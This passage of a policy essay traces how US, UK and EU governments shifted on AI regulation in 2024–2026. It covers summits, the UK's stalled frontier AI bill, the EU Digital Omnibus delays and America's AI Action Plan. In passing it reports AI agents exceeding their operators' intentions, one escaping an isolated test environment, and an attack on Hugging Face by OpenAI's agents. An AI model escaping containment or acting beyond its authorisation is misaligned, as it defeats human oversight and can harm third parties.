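Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", CSIS reported. He wanted governments to treat security risks more urgently, but also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He shared one of Vance's main fears but drew a different conclusion from it. Anthropic sells frontier models, so Vance's question about incumbents applies to Amodei too. Still, the two positions are compatible, because a government can try to keep its lead over China while requiring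 its own developers to test for dangerous abilities.

Within three weeks of Vance's speech, Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed it as a "much-needed paradigm shift" and argued that AI policy should rely mainly on existing laws, with new rules based on risk. He then applied Vance's criticism of Europe to American states. He warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering EU-style regulation, and that the United States risked falling behind unless Congress set a single national strategy.

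India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Macron said there that "the real name is simpler: AI together", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. The American delegation promoted AI adoption and exports, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, led the delegation and spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". Vance had been less categorical in Paris, where he said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it.

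### The five questions in Paris

| | Vance | Macron | Von der Leyen | Modi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss named | A new industrial revolution and the future of the Founders' project | Speed and investment | A leading place in AI | Access to computing power, data and talent |
| Who would bear it | The United States and its allies | France and Europe | Europe | The Global South |
| Ranked above harm from AI? | By implication | No | No | No |
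| Motive ascribed to the cautious | Self-interest among incumbents, and timidity | None | None | None |

No legal act followed directly from Vance's speech. The summit statement was not binding, so the US changed no law by refusing to sign it. The administration did quote the speech in its AI Action Plan that July. The European promises to cut red tape had a more obvious target, because the EU already had an AI law it could amend.

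## How Britain and the European Union changed course

The European leaders who promised in Paris to cut red tape were responding to a well-established worry at home that caution about AI was holding Britain and the EU back. People in both London and Brussels had begun to raise it before Trump returned to office. Britain had a public institute that tested frontier models but no law governing them. The EU's AI Act covered both frontier models and many everyday uses of AI.

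### The Lords committee's warning

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Members feared that Britain would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on a few foreign technology companies. The law firm Burges Salmon quoted the chair, Baroness Stowell, as warning against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks".

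As evidence, the committee cited changes that ministers made in 2023. They disbanded the AI Council, which promoted the use of AI in business, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They also turned a taskforce on AI models into the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the government's work on AI remained balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed, and the committee found several programmes that supported her view.

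The committee therefore had good evidence that ministers' attention had shifted, but its warning about competitors was a forecast. It also argued that safety depends on a strong industry. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told members that AI safety often requires the skills people gain by working on commercial models. If so, neglecting industry would eventually weaken the safety institute too.

Andreessen Horowitz played a small part in this. The committee cited the firm's written evidence when it warned about ceding commercial advantage to states that did not share British values. But it heard from 41 expert witnesses, and some of its conclusions conflicted with Andreessen's manifesto. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It thought a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 British deaths and tens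 of billions in damage, was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out. It considered fears of human extinction exaggerated.

Members recalled two British mistakes. The Red Flag Act of 1865 was too cautious, requiring someone to walk in front of a motor car waving a flag. Seat belts had existed since 1885, but drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

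Labour won the general election in July 2024. The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. In *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the law firm Hogan Lovells noticed a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

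Clifford wrote that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". This differs from the greater-danger claim because he was comparing too little investment with too much, and a country that builds too many data centres mainly loses money. He did not say that testing models or regulating their developers was more dangerous than the models.

He called Britain's light approach to regulation a source of strength compared with "more regulated jurisdictions", but he also wanted to expand the AI Safety Institute and said the government must quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models. His boldest proposal was that, if existing regulators failed to promote innovation, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" might license trials of AI products and override those regulators' rules. He suggested starting on a small scale and making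 the body liable for the risks.

Clifford wrote that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, citing a report the consultancy Public First wrote for Google. When the UK government launched the plan, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". According to the accountants' association AIA (2025), this gain could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade.

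Later estimates were more modest. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) suggests, using figures from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI might make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Clifford's estimate was for the same amount in about half the time. Like Encina's figures for California, these estimates show how much was at stake but not how much of it a safety law would cost.

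### What the institute lost and kept

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, the change would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) described this message as very similar to the American one.

Unlike Vance, Kyle treated safety work as a condition of growth in his explanation to Parliament, as von der Leyen had in Paris. After describing the prosperity that AI might bring, Kyle (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute* that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents".

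The institute dropped the word "safety" from its name and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said it had never centred on those subjects, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Their account is only partly convincing, because the government's founding document for the institute had listed societal impacts among the subjects it would evaluate. The Lords committee had also asked for ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's department kept some work on bias, but in other programmes.

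The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the testing of frontier models. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and was told to test models from any country. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) also kept the most speculative danger within the institute's remit. He cited Yoshua Bengio's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain must not ignore these risks.

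### The frontier AI bill that never appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In its reply to Clifford's plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would consult on such a law in spring 2025 and intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. Spring passed without a consultation, and the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

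Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a law. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In one, an agent exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Another happened during the institute's own tests. Narayan added that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented these incidents, which is at least as good a reason to require those practices as to leave them voluntary.

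By October, the government was "struggling to agree on how far rules should go", Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named the existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a possible route to stronger protections. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers then proposed a new clause for the bill, which would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The cybersecurity bill might therefore give Britain some of the powers of a frontier AI law.

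In November the Commons business committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, and the committee noted that nothing obliges a company to act when its safety assessment differs from the institute's.

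On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI able to improve itself was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". He wanted countries to agree on safeguards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would seek that agreement before introducing its own AI law.

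The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also feared that Britain might lose its access to frontier models if it passed a law, and he called compulsory testing before release counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials similarly feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

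This is an unusual version of the claim that caution does harm, because one of the possible losses is safety. If companies stopped showing the institute their models, Britain would know less about the dangers. The fear is reasonable while access depends on the companies' goodwill, but the Commons committee wanted a law to end that dependence. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests that they will accept some duties to keep a large market. Britain is a smaller market and would have less leverage.

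### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It permits "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or running critical infrastructure, but a company that provides a system for these uses must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and check before sale that the system meets these requirements.

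Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU regulates AI both by its use, as Newsom had wanted California to do, and by the amount of computation used in training.

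The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later.

### Draghi's report on competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the European Commission had asked him to write. He called Europe's low productivity growth an "existential challenge". He found that, excluding the technology sector, the EU's productivity had grown about as fast as America's over the previous twenty years. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and American developers had built about 70% of the leading AI models since 2017.

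Draghi wrote that the EU's stance on technology companies "hampers innovation". He counted around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that many of the laws were precautionary, dictating business practices in advance, and gave the AI Act's compute threshold as an example. He also blamed limits on the use of data, a subject economists have examined in many studies of the EU's data protection law.

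Draghi's figures show that Europe was behind, but they are much weaker evidence that AI regulation was the cause. The AI Act had been in force for about five weeks when he published, and its duties for models were almost a year away, so it could hardly have produced a gap that had been growing since 2017. Companies might have held back in anticipation of the Act, but a count of laws cannot show whether they did. Draghi also named other causes, including high energy prices, a fragmented single market and a shortage of venture capital (EU funds raised only about 5% of the world total). The legal scholar Anu Bradford gives a similar list and thinks these obstacles explain the gap better than digital regulation does.

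Draghi's claim about costs covered several laws together. He thought slow growth threatened the EU's whole way of life, but he did not compare that threat with the harm AI might do.

### The liability directive and the calls for a pause

The Commission's first clear retreat was on the AI Liability Directive, which was still only a proposal. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to help people who sued over harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company could show otherwise.

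The Commission announced in a work programme dated 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, that it would withdraw the proposal. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" between the governments and Parliament. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through Parliament, called the decision a strategic mistake and said that legal uncertainty would benefit only big technology companies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had studied the proposal for Parliament, had recommended a broader EU regulation on software liability, partly to keep national laws from diverging. Von der Leyen also made that argument for the AI Act in Paris.

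Injured people still had a remedy after the withdrawal. A revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. But it deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone wrongly rejected for a job by a biased system.

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the AI Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that there would be no stopped clock, no grace period and no pause. In September Draghi also called for a pause, but only to the rules for high-risk AI systems. He said the Act's earlier bans had taken effect without major complications.

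### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed a delay four months after ruling one out. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, and Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Without it, the main high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August.

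| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Commission's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Once standards were ready, by December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Once standards were ready, by August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 |
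| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | February 2027 for systems already on sale | December 2026 |

The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The act sets general requirements, and European standards bodies write the standards that tell companies how to meet them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explained that companies needed the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Parliament gave the same reason and said that the deal kept the act's main provisions and its risk-based approach, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

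The amendments also removed some overlapping rules for machinery and banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists further changes, including extending some exemptions for small firms to slightly larger ones and letting companies process personal data where strictly necessary to correct bias. The European Commission promised "safer and simpler rules" and stronger enforcement powers for its AI Office in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

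Critics had already rejected that description. Before the Commission published the package, 127 civil-society groups and unions called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They objected to proposed changes to both data protection rules and the AI Act. Socialist, liberal and Green members of the European Parliament also protested against leaked drafts.

The Commission's defence is right about some of the changes. Removing a duplicate rule for machinery saves money without necessarily making anyone less safe. The defence is less persuasive about the delay, because postponing a duty does not make it simpler. A person applying for a job in early 2027 will lack protections the original act would have given them by then. The delay still had a good justification, since regulators would have struggled to enforce requirements that nobody had translated into standards. But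 companies help write those standards, so repeated extensions would reward them for working slowly.

### American pressure, industry and Europe's own worries

Much of the change began before Trump returned to office. The Lords committee reported in February 2024, Draghi reported that September, and Clifford's plan came out a week before Trump's inauguration. All three feared falling behind America and China, and that fear did not depend on prompting from American officials.

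American influence is easier to see in Britain's later choices. Kyle dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work within weeks of Trump's order against "ideological bias" in AI, though the timing alone does not prove a connection. By December 2026 the US had influence over Britain without making threats, because ministers feared losing access to American models.

The pressure was more open in Brussels. American officials lobbied against the code of practice for general-purpose models in the spring of 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought harmed American companies. But the Omnibus did not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models, and American companies built most of the largest of these models. Its delay to the rules for high-risk systems helped anyone who sold or used those systems, including many European manufacturers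 and banks.

The result is closer to what European industry requested, although companies had wanted a two-year pause that also covered general-purpose models. They got a delay of sixteen months for high-risk uses and a year for products. Pressure from industry and the missing standards probably explain the delay better than American pressure does, and governments were willing to listen to industry because they were worried about growth. American pressure may have made them act sooner. Its effect on the liability directive is harder to judge, because governments had been deadlocked over the directive before Vance spoke.

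### The five questions in London and Brussels

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Loss named | Growth and influence, and later access to frontier models | Productivity and innovation |
| Who would bear it | British workers and firms, and the institute that tests models | European companies and, through slower growth, the public |
| Ranked above harm from AI? | No. Clifford ranked underinvestment above overinvestment | No |
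| Motive ascribed to the cautious | None by ministers. The Lords committee warned of regulatory capture | None by Draghi or the Commission |
| Legal act | No frontier AI law. The cyber bill had not passed by early December 2026 | Liability proposal withdrawn, and parts of the AI Act delayed and amended |

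## America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

In July 2025, while the European Commission was still ruling out a pause to its AI Act, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan calls for fewer rules on the companies that build AI, but it also contains more safety work than one would expect from Vance's speech in Paris.

The plan has no legal force of its own. It lists about 90 actions for federal agencies, which then have to carry them out under existing law. Order 14179 gave officials 180 days to produce it, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

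### How the White House made the plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for the plan and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with federal officials, and to let it keep training models on copyrighted work. It presented both requests as ways to stay ahead of China. Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national-security risks, tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity by 2027.

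More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers wrote to oppose the copyright request. The day before the plan came out, over 90 labour, consumer and civil-rights groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", complaining that technology companies had too much influence over the official one.

Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Dean Ball, a policy adviser in Kratsios's office, was the main drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The White House released the plan on 23 July at an event in Washington whose hosts included *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-presents. Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" in the White House's announcement,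 *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Trump told the audience that America had started the AI race and would win it. He called for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones. He also said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book or article their models learned from, though the plan does not mention copyright.

Trump then signed three executive orders. One sped up permits for data centres, and another promoted exports of American chips, models and software as a package. The third told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". This imposed a new rule about model behaviour on developers who wanted federal contracts, although the administration had promised deregulation that same day.

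The next day the White House collected the industry's reactions in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Meta, Amazon and IBM praised the plan, as did trade groups for soft drinks and mining. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own comments and welcomed the stronger safety testing, but also asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks". Press releases like this leave out critics, but the praise is still further evidence against Vance's charge that large incumbents want regulation.

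### The argument for fewer rules

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio begin by presenting AI as a race. They write that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They expect an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and call this opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, observed that the plan makes AI dominance a foundation of national security.

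The next steps in the argument are that private companies will have to win the race and that regulation slows them down. The claim about regulation has the least support. The White House quotes Vance's Paris speech, in which he said that onerous regulation would benefit incumbents and paralyse AI, then adds, "That is why President Trump rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one." But Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks before Vance spoke. The quotation restates the administration's view and is not evidence for it.

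The plan's first footnote cites Executive Order 14179, and its second cites Vance's speech. All 30 footnotes cite laws, orders, other government documents or the speech, and none cites a study of what AI regulation costs.

Later passages are more careful. On red tape, the White House writes only that Biden's Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is easier to defend than "dangerous", since the order's existing duties were light but agencies were still writing rules under it. The White House adds that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", wording that leaves room for more rules later.

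America's AI Action Plan also gives a reason to want more standards. It argues that the main bottleneck may now be slow adoption by large organisations, especially in fields such as healthcare. The causes it lists include complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that cannot tell whether a diagnostic system is reliable has good reason not to buy it. In Paris, Macron used much the same argument to support regulation. The White House preferred voluntary standards and "sandboxes" in which companies could test AI tools with a regulator's support.

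### The rules it set out to remove

The plan told federal officials to

- ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI;
- find, revise or repeal any that do so unnecessarily;
- review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, and seek to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation";
- consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money;
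- examine whether state AI laws interfere with the work of the Federal Communications Commission.

The science office issued the request to businesses in September 2025, two months after the plan. The request is a sensible way to find out what regulation costs, but it would have been more useful before the White House concluded that regulation was holding AI back.

As a result of the review, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, set aside one of its orders in December 2025, citing the Action Plan. The 2024 order had barred a company called Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write detailed fake customer reviews. Republican commissioners had objected from the start that the case punished the company for what users might do with its tool.

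Their objection is reasonable, but the wider review is hard to reconcile with Adam Thierer's case for permissionless innovation, which relies on consumer protection law and lawsuits instead of advance rules. If an administration removes those rules and also weakens enforcement after the fact, the public has less protection.

The funding condition was milder than the rest of the passage suggests. Agencies were to limit funding only if a state's AI rules might make it less effective, and the federal government was not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The plan also called for the standards institute NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk, but it did not call for the guide to be withdrawn.

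### The safety work inside the plan

The plan's section on research is more cautious than its introduction might suggest. The White House writes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and its use risky where lives are at stake.

The plan therefore called for a research programme under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on three problems. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Control means keeping a system within limits even if it does not behave as its makers intended. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Safety researchers had been asking for money for this work, but the White House presented it as a way for the armed forces to make fuller use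 of AI, and therefore as part of winning the AI race.

The plan called for NIST and CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, to write guidelines for federal agencies on evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how reliably it does it, and to improve the underlying science. It also recommended that regulators eventually explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This wording is cautious, but it allows a test result to have legal consequences.

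The plan's passage on national security resembles the Bletchley Declaration. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was to test frontier models for these risks with their developers. The White House reasoned that, because America led in AI, the dangers in American models would show what its adversaries would soon have. This is a good argument for testing, but it works only if the government sees the most capable models, and the plan gave CAISI no power to demand access to them.

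The plan was strictest on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with an AI system's help might order the parts of a dangerous virus. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both the requested sequences and the customers, and it called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is precaution in the ordinary sense, because it is a binding rule against a harm that has not yet happened, but it applies to laboratories and not to AI developers.

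The plan also included measures to prepare for AI failures. It called for a centre where operators of power grids and other infrastructure could share warnings about AI security, and for the government to extend its cyber-emergency procedures to cover AI systems. Officials were to work with industry on response standards to minimize the damage from failing systems.

The plan is weakest on open models. The White House wanted to encourage them because startups and researchers can use them freely, and because they might become world standards. It left the decision to release one entirely to the developer. The plan did not propose testing models before their weights become public, although a government that expects frontier models to soon help with biological weapons has a strong reason to do so.

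So the plan stops short of claiming that caution about AI is a greater danger than AI. Its introduction calls Biden's policies "dangerous", but 20 pages later it describes dangers from the technology as well, and it never compares the two. It also assigns agencies to deal with harm from AI. The plan opposes one form of caution, binding duties on developers, and supports several others. In the terms used so far, it makes the cost claim with very high stakes.

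### What it would mean to win

The case against binding duties depends on the AI race, which the plan describes in two ways. It compares the AI race to the space race, which ended when astronauts reached the Moon in 1969. But it also says the winner will be the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", which is closer to market share, something a country can gain or lose every year.

A company that spends a month testing a model loses about a month of sales if the competition is for market share. A month might decide the outcome if the competition is to build the first system that can improve itself beyond any rival's reach, but that system would also be the one most worth testing.

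Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examined this second case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, a rival would have a motive to sabotage or attack the leader before the leader built it, and a system strong enough to defeat an army might be too strong for its makers to control. The assumptions that make the race seem necessary therefore also make it dangerous to win. Their argument does not apply to the milder competition for customers and standards, which is most of what the Action Plan describes.

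### Whether safety rules would hand China the lead

If American developers were six months ahead and a rule made them hold back each finished model for 30 days of tests, their lead in released models would fall to five months. It would not fall by another month with each new model, because developers could train the next one while the government tested the last. A rule that stopped training, however, would slow the research itself. Biden's order required reports while training continued, so it was much closer to a testing delay than to a halt in training.

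The plan also puts more weight on problems other than caution. Its second part states that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. If electricity is the constraint, permits for power stations matter far more than safety reports, and a government can speed up the permits while still requiring the reports. The White House also stated that America led the world in data centres, computing hardware and models, a lead that had survived Biden's order.

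A defender of the plan could answer that small burdens add up, especially if 50 states each impose one, and that China has no such burdens. Trump himself said in November 2026 that China had no restrictions of this sort, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. For a public chatbot, these rules work much like a licensing requirement, which neither Biden's order nor California's SB 1047 contained.

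These rules mainly serve political control, and they exempt models that a company uses only for research or does not offer to the public in China. We can infer little from them about whether Beijing would accept tests for weapons risks. But Chinese developers became America's main rivals while working under binding rules that apply before release. Although they might have moved faster without those rules, their progress is evidence against the idea that any such rule must make a country fall behind in AI.

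It is also unclear whether the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help create one. Three days after the Action Plan appeared, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation. In November 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

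Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. A cautious American president would want a way to check what Chinese developers were doing before relying on Xi's words. That is a reason to work on verification, but it has little bearing on domestic tests that leave America's lead intact.

### The decisions on chip exports

Restricting advanced chips is the clearest way for the United States to slow China directly. The White House wrote that denying adversaries access to AI computing power was a matter of national security. It recommended checking the location of exported chips, watching for diversion through other countries, and extending export controls to more chipmaking equipment.

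The administration did not follow this line consistently. In April 2025 it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, about a week before the plan came out, it told Nvidia the sales could resume. In December Trump agreed to let the company sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

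Officials argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They could be right, and the plan uses similar reasoning about exports to allies. But it is hard to argue that the lead over China is too important to risk for the sake of safety reports while also letting China buy the chips it needs to catch up. Anthropic, which has long favoured strict controls, had asked for "strong export controls" in the same statement that praised the plan.

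The Commerce Department tightened policy again in November 2026, issuing a rule that would bring data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under new licensing requirements to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that a scandal over possible smuggling and espionage at Nvidia had given more influence to members of Congress who wanted stricter controls.

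Export controls are a form of regulation, and an expensive one. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when the government stopped its H20 sales. By imposing these controls, the administration accepted that a possible future harm can justify a large and certain cost to an American company. Its disagreement with supporters of safety rules is therefore about which harms are serious enough, and the plan gives no argument on that question.

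### From voluntary tests to the "hoax"

Sacks became the administration's most persistent critic of people who warned about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. A year later he had widened the charge to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections.

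Meanwhile the government moved towards more testing. In September 2025 CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the Chinese company's models repeated Communist Party narratives, as the plan had called for. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order on early access to frontier models. It called for developers to share new models voluntarily for up to 30 days before wider release, and it created a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could find and fix software flaws with the government's help. The Treasury had a leading role in the clearinghouse, which had a similar purpose to the warning centre in the 2025 plan.

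Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The tone did shift, but the substance is closer to an extension of the Action Plan, which had already told CAISI to test frontier models with their developers' agreement. The technology, however, had changed. Anthropic had announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and this helped inspire an earlier draft of the order, which Trump had backed away from.

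During drafting, the White House first proposed a 90-day review period, some in the industry wanted 14 days, and 30 was the compromise, according to 王 (2026), *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, on a Chinese military news site. The article also predicts that the voluntary scheme could become a requirement, because once the government has a standard for the most capable models, developers may have to meet it to win customers. That is plausible, though for now the government cannot block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Within a week, Trump had also told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

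The administration opposed new international institutions for governing AI. The Action Plan had criticised international bodies for too often favouring burdensome rules and "vague 'codes of conduct'". *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that American officials would press G20 countries not to create any new bodies to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

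By then some of the companies the plan was meant to help were asking for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, citing the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In 2025 OpenAI had cited that same pressure to argue against state laws and copyright limits.

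Trump's first response was fairly mild. Duster (2026) reported on 13 September, in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, that he opposed a slowdown but was not against some guardrails. The next day he wrote that the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes these posts. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it.

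This was a full statement of the claim that AI caution is the greater danger. If the harm from AI is imaginary, any loss to China must outweigh it, and no estimate is needed. Andreessen had reached the same conclusion in much the same way, but he gave reasons for thinking AI harmless, whereas Trump presented himself as the safeguard.

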